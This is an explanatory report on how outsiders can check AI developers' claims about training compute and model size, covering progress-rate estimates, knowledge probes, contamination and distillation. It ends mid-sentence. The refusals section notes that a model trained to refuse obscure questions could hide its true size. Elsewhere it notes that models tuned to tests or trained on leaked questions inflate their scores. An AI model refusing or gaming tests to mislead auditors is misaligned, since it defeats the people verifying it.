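Using regression, Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score between early 2023 and late 2024 by a factor of 7.5 on MMLU-Pro and 11 on MATH Level 5. The midpoints of their two periods are 19.5 months apart, so the yearly reductions are about 3.5× and 4.4×.

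### The cheapest model to reach a fixed score

A more direct method is to choose a score and track the least compute needed to reach it over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this for models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten tests. For each score in a series, Scher listed every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

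The median line fell by 16× a year. A weighted average of the lines fell by 57×, which became the 60× in the title.

Each line had only a handful of models on it, and the lines in the weighted average ranged from 9× to 30,000× a year. The steepest started with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less estimated compute, but methods didn't improve that much in a week. Without this line, the weighted average would be about 25× instead of 57×. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Continued for a year, that rate would be 5¹², or about 244 million×.

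The method's result also depends on how many models are in the data. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, after an adjustment for guessing, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. As with record scores, a larger sample is more likely to contain an outlier, which here may just be a model with a mistaken compute figure.

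Critics of Scher's post thought the figures were too high. One suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which used a lot of compute for their ability, had caused the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because newer models may be better tuned to the tests. The critic's own forecast implied that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 13× in the year after its release, compared with Scher's 20×. Both thought 3× a year was too low for matching an earlier model's ability.

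A comparison of two Alibaba models supports a high rate without any line fitting. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher. Scher calculates that it used about a tenth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall 40× a year. The newer model reasons before it answers, which helps its scores, but the two base models were also close in ability. Scher chose the pair partly because both were unusually efficient for their time, so the comparison shows that such a saving is possible, but not that it is typical.

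### Retraining old designs

Neither method can show which improvements produced the saving. Researchers can find out by retraining a model with one improvement removed and measuring how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this with small transformers, the design behind most current language models. Most single changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer, gives 21.7×, but making all the changes together saved only 7.9×.

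The 2024 regression implies a saving of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, and most of the difference seems to come from scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from about 8× for a relatively high loss to 29× for a lower one. Extending this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, gives:

| Improvement | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
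| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352× |
| Correcting the balance between model size and training text | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Together, after rounding | about 3,360× |

That is 2.1× a year over 11 years. The largest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation is very long, and a small error in the slope would change the total considerably.

If the result is roughly right, it weakens the case for using the historical rate of 3× a year. In the 30-fold claim, both models would almost certainly be transformers with a sensible balance of model size and training text. The older model would therefore already have the two largest savings in the table, so they couldn't explain why the newer one needed less compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how the measured rate depends on the comparison, using a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers.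 The series' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but it stays twice as efficient as dense transformers throughout, so the rate of progress relative to them is zero.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, extended the retraining method to data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public text dataset, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by 12× over the whole period, and better recipes reduced it by 3.7×. The product of these is 44×, but the measured reduction from changing both together was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years.

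This is the lowest rate for language models among the main estimates here, but the experiments didn't cover synthetic data or post-training, and they were too small to reveal improvements that help only large models. On the other hand, Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones.

### Rates that measure something else

In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed the Densing Law, which is about model size. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the model's own parameter count. The highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months, a growth rate of about 11× a year. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given performance would fall by a factor of about 116 over two years.

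A checker can't treat that as a 116-fold saving in compute. Training a model with an eleventh of the parameters on 11 times as much text takes the same compute, since 6 × *N* × *D* is unchanged. Developers often do train small models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. The Densing Law can therefore help a checker judge a surprising claim about a model's size, but it overstates the likely saving in training compute.

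Other estimates concern the compute needed to answer questions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates into a rate of 2.5× a year. Half the weight went to other researchers' estimate, inferred from prices, of how quickly the compute needed to answer GPQA Diamond questions at a given score had fallen. Tadepalli was mainly interested in the cost of running AI researchers, so the result is only loosely relevant to training. He notes that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

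Agreement between estimates is also sometimes weak evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known figures with similar halving times. The 2024 regression gives 8 months, a guess by Dario Amodei of about 4× a year gives 6 months, and the prices of answers give 7½ months. These are three different quantities, and their rates could easily be similar by coincidence.

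### The 30-fold claim at each rate

The table applies each training estimate to the company's claim. The last column divides 30 by the expected saving, so a number above 1 means the model did better than the trend.

| Estimate | Rate a year | Expected saving after two years | Claim ÷ expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 2.5× | 12 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 4.4× | 6.8 |
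| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 9× | 3.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 3.5× | 12× | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 36× | 0.8 |
| Anson Ho's own guess, Epoch AI | 10× | 100× | 0.3 |
| Scher's median, MIRI | 16× | 256× | 0.1 |
| Scher's weighted average, MIRI | 57× | about 3,200× | 0.01 |

Anson Ho's figure of 10× a year is a personal estimate from February 2026 that includes post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Over two years, that range compounds to savings of 4× to 2,500×. Scher's overall guess was 20×, with a range of 2× to 200×.

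### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of progress. Scher measures how little compute a developer needs to match an existing model, and so lets newer models learn from older ones. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excludes distilled models from its main estimate because their reported compute leaves out the compute used for the teacher model. Distillation can greatly reduce training compute without a two-year wait. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, a reduction of over 30×, which is as large as the company's claim.

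Reasoning training has a similar effect. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some tests as much as they would have with roughly 10 times more training compute. But these models also use more test-time compute, and Scher's index scores each one at its highest reasoning effort, so part of the measured reduction in training compute comes from the extra compute used to answer.

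Scores can also rise faster than ability. Developers learn which tests matter and tune their models for them, and test questions spread into training data. This raises estimates of progress based on benchmarks, but wouldn't affect the loss-based retraining experiments. Anson Ho thinks it is a reason for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models carry over some of their gains to other tasks.

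The estimates also depend on scale. If an improvement saves a larger share of compute at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10¹⁹, small experiments will miss some of its value, while a regression on models that grow every year may attribute savings to the passage of time when they came from scale.

A checker should therefore choose the rate that fits the two models being compared, rather than average all the rates. If neither model was distilled or trained to reason, and their designs are similar, the lower rates fit better and a 30-fold reduction in compute should be questioned. A reduction of that size is ordinary if the newer model was distilled from a stronger one and reasons before it answers.

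### Cut-offs that go out of date

Suppose a regulator investigated every model that matched an older model's score using a tenth of the compute. If the compute needed for a given score falls 3× a year, ordinary progress would produce that reduction in 25 months. At 16× a year it would take 10 months, and at 57× less than 7. After that, a typical model would trigger an investigation even if its developer had reported honestly.

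The cut-off could rise with the age of the older model, but uncertainty about the rate also has a larger effect as the age gap grows. Assuming 16× a year instead of 3× multiplies the expected saving by 2.3 after six months, 5.3 after one year and 28 after two. A checker should therefore compare models released close together, and refit any curve often enough to keep the time correction small.

The correction also differs between tests. The capability boundary moved more for mathematics than for most other subjects. The compute needed for a given score seems to fall less quickly on tests of factual knowledge, because factual knowledge depends more closely on a model's size.

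Individual models can differ widely from the average rate, even if that rate is correct. At 3× a year, the company's claimed 30-fold saving over two years is 3.3 times better than expected, which is much smaller than the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found. On that evidence, the claim would be a good reason to ask how the company achieved the saving, but poor evidence that it had under-reported its compute.

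## Estimating model size from the facts a model knows

An outsider can estimate how many parameters a model has by testing how many obscure facts it can recall. Stored facts take up space, and a model that hasn't stored a fact such as the year a particular small museum opened can only guess it. Better training methods can help a model reason with less compute, but no method lets it work out such a fact. The estimate is useful mainly for closed models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

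### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure stored facts in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers. A year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500).

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much factual information models can store by training them on short biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. There were about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so one person's details came to 47.6 bits. The paper tested models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and calculated how much they had stored from the probability they gave to the right answers. This ranged from zero bits per person, for a model that did no better than chance, to 47.6, for one that gave the right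 answers a probability of 1. After enough training, the models that stored the most per parameter held slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. Rounding the parameters to 8-bit numbers made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text with no pattern. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits, or 11 per token. They trained the models on more and more sequences until the amount stored stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences' worth. Overall, the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

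The number of bits a model holds per parameter depends on what it has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels, in which transformers held only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

### A lower bound on size

Dividing the bits a model knows by the bits each parameter can hold gives a minimum size:

parameters ≥ bits of known facts ÷ bits per parameter

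Suppose a developer claims that a model has 500 million parameters. A checker has a list of 100 million people like the invented ones, asks about a random sample, and finds that the model gives all the details correctly for half of them. The model therefore stores about 2.4 billion bits (50 million people × 47.6 bits each). That takes 1.2 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 660 million at 3.6, so the claim looks false at either rate. It is still possible in theory, because a 16-bit parameter could hold up to 16 bits, and 150 million such parameters would be enough.

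For real models, this lower bound on model size is usually too low to be useful. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, a model could store all of it in about 7 billion parameters, and many models are far larger.

### How often a model must see a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times, and reached 2 bits only after about 1,000 times. The wording could vary between exposures, so a single pass through a large web crawl might show a model a popular fact a million times.

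This links a model's knowledge to the amount of text it trained on. Each of the invented biographies is roughly 70 tokens long. A 7-billion-parameter model storing 2 bits per parameter would hold the details of about 290 million people, and showing it each biography 1,000 times would take about 21 trillion tokens. At 1 bit per parameter and 100 exposures per biography, the total would be about 1 trillion tokens. A model that knew twice as much as another of the same size might therefore have trained on 20 times as much text.

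A checker can't reverse this calculation for a real model, because the result also depends on the rest of the training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures to each fact. Starting each useful passage with a marker, much like the name of a reliable website, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Two developers could therefore truthfully report the same number of tokens for models that know very different amounts.

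Testing whether a model has memorized particular passages doesn't show how much data it was trained on. Morris and colleagues tried to tell from a model's loss on a passage whether the passage was in its training text, and found this harder as the training text grew relative to the model. Their fitted formula predicts that the test will do no better than chance on an average passage once a model has been trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, and IBM's Granite 3.0 8B was trained on 1,500.

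### A test made of obscure questions

A checker can avoid counting bits by comparing a closed model's knowledge with that of open models of known size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this with 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of 200. (Li is Bojie Li of Pine AI, not Allen-Zhu's co-author.) The tiers are based on the answers of six reference models. For example, a question went into tier 4 if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third did not.

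| Tier | Example | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Norway? | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters |
| 2 | Who composed the Enigma Variations? | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion |
| 3 | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
| 4 | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? | Qwen 3, 235 billion |
| 5 | In what year was the town of Eliot in Maine founded? | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion |
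| 6 | In what year was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed |
| 7 | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill? | None answered correctly |

Most of the harder questions came from public databases, because a language model can only write obscure questions that it can answer itself. In 345 questions, the model being tested had to name both a computer scientist's field and a paper, system, institution or co-author, which made a lucky guess less likely.

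A model's score is the average of the shares it gets right in the seven tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ *N*

Here *N* is the total number of parameters in billions, so a model ten times as large scores about 16 percentage points higher. Rearranging the formula gives the estimated size:

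*N* = 10^((score − 0.242) ÷ 0.159)

Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). In leave-one-out cross-validation, the median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of estimates within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. The 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate.

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than a dense model of the same total size. Because scores track active parameters less closely, there is a limit to how well the test can be used to check training compute. Li's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is 642 billion parameters, close to the true 671 billion, but the model's training compute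 depends on the 37 billion that are active. A developer could understate the active count without affecting the test result.

Unlike the curves that relate compute to benchmark scores, the relation between knowledge and size doesn't seem to go out of date. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on questions about obscure facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month at a given size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. The Densing Law's steady fall in the size needed for a given performance therefore doesn't seem to apply to obscure facts. A slow trend is still possible. At the top of Li's 95% range, 0.33 points a month, the size needed for a given score would fall by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

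### Checking a claimed size

Suppose a developer says that a closed model has 30 billion parameters in total, and the model scores 60.8%. The formula gives an estimate of 200 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of about 63 billion to 640 billion. The estimate is 6.7 times the claimed size, which is well below the interval. A typical 30-billion-parameter model would score about 48%.

If the developer had claimed 100 billion parameters, the model would pass. The estimate would be twice the claim, and more than a quarter of the open models had errors at least that large. The expected score for a model of that size is 56%, less than 5 points below the model's score.

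A model can also fail the test when its developer reports its size honestly. If the errors are symmetrical, about 5% of such models will have estimates more than 3.2 times too high. The largest overestimate in Li's table of results is for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Li's formula gives 1.5 trillion, 5.4 times the actual number. The paper's text gives a factor of 7.0 for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, but the table gives 1.2 for the same model, so it is unclear whether the estimate for any honestly reported model has been as far off as the one in the example.

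### Refusals, reasoning and leaked questions

A refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer, so a model that often refuses looks smaller than it is. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, a gap that would imply, if taken literally, that the newer model was 22 times smaller. Li therefore treats estimates for such models as lower bounds. A developer could hide a model's size by training the model to refuse obscure questions.

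Reasoning before answering can also change the size estimate. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the formula gives 181 billion when the model answers directly and 2.2 trillion when it reasons first. Reasoning made much less difference in most of Li's 30 comparisons, but a checker should still test both settings.

Other problems make a model look larger than it is. For example, a closed model might run undisclosed web searches before answering. Li thinks this is unlikely for the models tested, because a search engine would presumably find many of the tier 7 answers, and none of the models got more than about 28% of those questions right.

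A developer might also train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. All 1,400 answers, at roughly 9 bits each, would fit into about 6,300 parameters, so even a tiny model could memorise them. Li's paper says the questions should stay private but elsewhere says the full set is public. A checker should therefore use the same procedure to write new questions, which Li says takes a few hours.

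### The dispute over scoring

The first version of the study estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the estimate spread widely online. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran the code and found two serious problems.

Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could get a negative score in a difficult tier. The paper said these negative scores counted, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more often, and it flattened the fitted line relating score to model size. On a flatter line, the same lead in score corresponds to a much larger lead in size.

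The critics also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several researchers or places shared a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters.

Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The figures above come from the revised version, which removes 89 flawed questions and no longer penalises wrong answers.

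| Analysis | Estimate for GPT-5.5 (trillion parameters) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | 9.7 | 3.2–29 |
| Sturb and LawrenceC | 1.5 | 0.26–8.3 |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |

The intervals account for differences between models but not for the choice of scoring rule. In the revised study, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 2 points lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 trillion parameters to 1.3 trillion and raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion. The R² for open models stays between 0.91 and 0.94, so the fit doesn't show which rule is right. GPT-5.5 is also estimated to be larger than almost all the models used for the fit, only a few of which have 1 trillion parameters or more.

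The central idea was better supported than the estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC found no improvement over time in any of their tests, even after allowing for differences between developers and model families. They were less impressed by the advantage of total over active parameters. In the first version, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones, a smaller difference than one would expect from the R² values.

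A checker could test a claim such as the 30 billion above under several scoring rules and treat it as suspicious only if it fails under all of them.

### Famous texts instead of obscure facts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead estimates a model's size from how well it remembers famous texts. Almost every developer's training data includes the Bible, *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*, so differences in how well models remember them should come mainly from size. Nikolić gave models fragments of 37 such texts, each 4 to 24 tokens long, and asked for the next word. Nikolić then fitted the sizes of 19 dense models to a single number summarising each model's accuracy. When each model was left out of the fit in turn, its estimated size was within a factor of 2 of its actual size.

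The method gives only a lower bound for mixture-of-experts models. Nikolić set this bound at half the estimated size or the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly beat, whichever was larger. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound was between 11% and 86% of the true size. With so few models tested, though, the bound could still exceed the true size for as many as 17% of such models.

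A checker needs a lower bound to challenge a claimed size that looks too small, but these bounds are often weak. Nikolić's lower bound for GPT-4.1 is 111 billion parameters, while Li's interval runs from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. The two are compatible, because if GPT-4.1 had 677 billion parameters, Nikolić's bound would be 16% of its true size, which is within the range that Nikolić found for open models. A claim between the two lower bounds, such as 300 billion parameters, would pass Nikolić's test but fail Li's.

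### Estimates from speed and price

Before these tests, outsiders usually estimated a closed model's size from how fast it answered and what the developer charged. To produce a token, a server has to read the active parameters from its chips' memory. Eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes a second, so at 100 tokens a second they can read at most 270 billion bytes per token. That is 270 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 135 billion at 16.

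This is an upper limit on active parameters, and it depends on guesses about the hardware. If the developer uses twice as many chips, the limit doubles. Some systems also produce several tokens each time they read the parameters, which would raise the limit. A slow model isn't necessarily large, because the developer may be serving many customers on the same chips. Price is an even weaker guide, because outsiders don't know the profit margin and the developer may be selling at a loss. Li puts the uncertainty of estimates from speed and price at more than a factor of 2, which is still less than the factor of 3.2 for the knowledge test.

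Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, use a different measurement of speed, the delay before the first token of an answer. They first estimate how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, based on the limited information that a developer's public interface returns. They then combine this estimate with the delay to estimate the number of layers and parameters. Across 32 open models, the first estimate was off by 23% on average. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimated parameter count was accurate to within 53%.

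Li suggests combining the knowledge test with estimates from speed and price to narrow the range. These methods also complement each other because knowledge depends mostly on total parameters, while the speed of producing tokens depends mostly on active parameters. None of them gives the number of training tokens, which a check on training compute also requires.

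## Honest reasons for scoring above the compute reported

If a model scores 10 points above the GPQA Diamond trend, reaching that score would normally take 6.8 times its reported training compute. The developer may have under-reported compute, but the gap could also come from training on similar questions, leaked test questions, a teacher model whose compute nobody counted, or extra computation when the model answers. An outsider can often identify the cause by retesting the model under different conditions.

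### Practice on the type of question

Training a model on a type of question can raise its score without teaching it anything about the subject. Developers add question-and-answer text to the training data, or choose the data mixture that scores best on popular tests in trial runs. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, because the model need not see any of the test's own questions.

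They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on two tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to describe this kind of training, and fitted:

score = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *new*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the training compute, and *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. The variable *new* is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

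The researchers then trained every model for three passes over the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU or 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between them was small and not statistically significant.

This practice takes very little compute. Three passes over the mathematics problems come to about 600 million tokens, or 0.06% of a run on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer could report it in full without noticeably changing the total. But it can greatly affect a plausibility check. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² FLOP, but after 64,000 practice examples they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 17 times less.

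To test whether practice could cause such a lead, the researchers trained copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies outscored the originals by a margin similar to the newer models' lead, and this margin disappeared once both the copies and the originals had further practice.

The newer models' lead also depended on the format of the questions. Evaluators usually score two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but a large lead appeared when the researchers listed the options as MMLU does. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when they stopped listing the options. Leaked questions would probably have helped in either format, so skill at multiple choice is the better explanation for the lead.

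A checker can train the suspect model and its comparison models on the same practice data and see whether the suspect model still scores higher. This requires the models' weights and enough suitable data. Changing the test's format takes less work, but comparing the probabilities of answers still requires more access than the developers of many closed models provide.

Scores on reasoning tests depend heavily on the practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that the choice of practice data changed one small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by over 16 points. They propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. The model practises first on that question and then on the test's own questions, without seeing their answers. In the second stage, training rewards the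 model for giving its own most frequent answer.

They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that others had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions originally led the base model by 27 points on average. Under this method the lead nearly vanished, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of the stronger R1, kept an advantage. The method may therefore help a checker distinguish practice from distillation.

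The method could also bring out answers that the base model had already memorised. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports that 32.0% of MATH-500 and 14.1% of MMLU appear in commonly used open training datasets. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, and the scores were almost the same. The extra practice itself therefore probably did not cause overfitting, but the base model could have memorised questions in both halves.

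Developers can also prepare a model for tests by choosing pre-training text that resembles them. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), this reduced the compute needed to reach a given average score on a set of benchmarks by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 compared with existing data selection methods. Choosing text to match a single benchmark often lowered scores on others, so a checker could look for a lead confined to a few well-known tests.

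Differences in training for the test tasks may explain much of the difference in efficiency between model families. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Pythia and Llama 2 at first, but all three followed similar trends after equal training for the tasks. Equal training also shrank the measured improvement since November 2023 in the best scores for a given compute to a sixth of its size.

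### Leaked test questions

A model that has seen a question and its answer can recall the answer instead of working it out. New questions remove this advantage. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

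The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and they discarded a third of their 2,108 drafts because a second person didn't get the same answer. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

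The table shows how far scores fell from GSM8K to GSM1k. A negative number means that the model did better on the new problems.

| Family | Models tested | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Gemma | 4 | −0.1 to 4.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
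| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

A small drop in one model's score is weak evidence, since the standard error is about 2 points for phi-2, a small Microsoft model. A pattern of drops across a model family is better evidence. The result also depends on the worked examples in the prompt. With a different set, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from a 3.1-point gain to a 6.4-point drop.

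Memorised questions explain only part of the pattern. Models that gave the old questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model built on Mistral 7B dropped 7.2 points although it gave the questions a fairly low probability. The researchers suspect that its training on reasoning steps had passed on information about the solutions. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training text.

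Phi-2 scored 56.6% on the old problems and 50.4% on the new ones. If leaks raised a GPQA Diamond score by about the same 6 points, the 12-point rule would overestimate compute roughly threefold. But leaked questions can't explain why phi-2's score on the new problems was still close to the 54.4% of Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

These results date from 2024, when leading models already solved over 90% of GSM8K. A more recent study used the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on the capability boundary covered thousands of models, looked for signs that models released after the competition had seen its problems. They fitted:

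logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × *late*

The logit of a score *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The variable *late* is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025. All the models came out after MATH-500, so any of them could have trained on it, but only the late ones could have trained on AIME 2025. If they did, their AIME scores should be unusually high for their MATH-500 scores, and γ should be positive.

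Among 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), so the test gave no clear evidence of contamination but couldn't rule out a modest effect. Even a significant result would have been ambiguous, because newer training methods might help more on AIME than on MATH-500. And since γ is an average, it can't show that any individual model is free of contamination.

A leaked test set can lower a model's loss on that test so much that the loss can't be used to estimate compute. In controlled experiments for *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers added copies of the MATH test set to the pre-training data of small models. With a single copy, almost every model had a lower loss on the test than the fitted scaling law predicts for any amount of compute spent on clean text.

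Extra training on new text weakened the effect of leaked test copies. Such training normally lowers the loss on the test, but it raised the loss when the data contained enough copies. This took 32 copies for models with 34 million parameters but only one for models with 93 million. If the trend continues, a few copies leaked early in a very long training run may matter little for a large model. The experiments were far too small to establish this, and they don't cover leaks in later fine-tuning.

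To test for a leak, a checker should write new questions of matched difficulty and compare the suspect model's drop in score with those of other models. But new questions don't remove the benefit of practice. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found that familiarity with a type of data still helped time-series forecasting models on data published after every model's release.

A developer can also search its own training data for test items, which outsiders usually can't do. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Publishing such a search would make a claim of clean data easier to assess, though outsiders would still have to trust that the developer had searched all of its data.

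### Teachers missing from the total

Phi-2's training data helps explain its score on new problems. Microsoft trained the phi models partly on textbook-style text written by larger OpenAI models. A small model can learn more from clear explanations than from the same amount of ordinary web text, and its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger models.

Distillation can require very little added training compute. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each. They selected 1,000 difficult and varied examples and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

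| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 after fine-tuning | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, also made to reason longer | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Assuming 40% utilisation, the fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. If Alibaba trained the original model on as much text as the 72-billion-parameter model in the same family, the original training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 350,000 times as much. Yet the 7.6-point gain on GPQA Diamond from fine-tuning would normally require about four times the original model's compute.

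Choosing 1,000 examples at random or by a single criterion lowered the AIME score by about 30 points on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the 1,000 actually used. The 7 GPU-hours therefore also exclude the work of producing and filtering the unused examples.

A checker can calculate how much a student's total omits. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the method in which the student learns from the probabilities that a teacher assigns to each possible next token. Using the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for a forward pass, it becomes:

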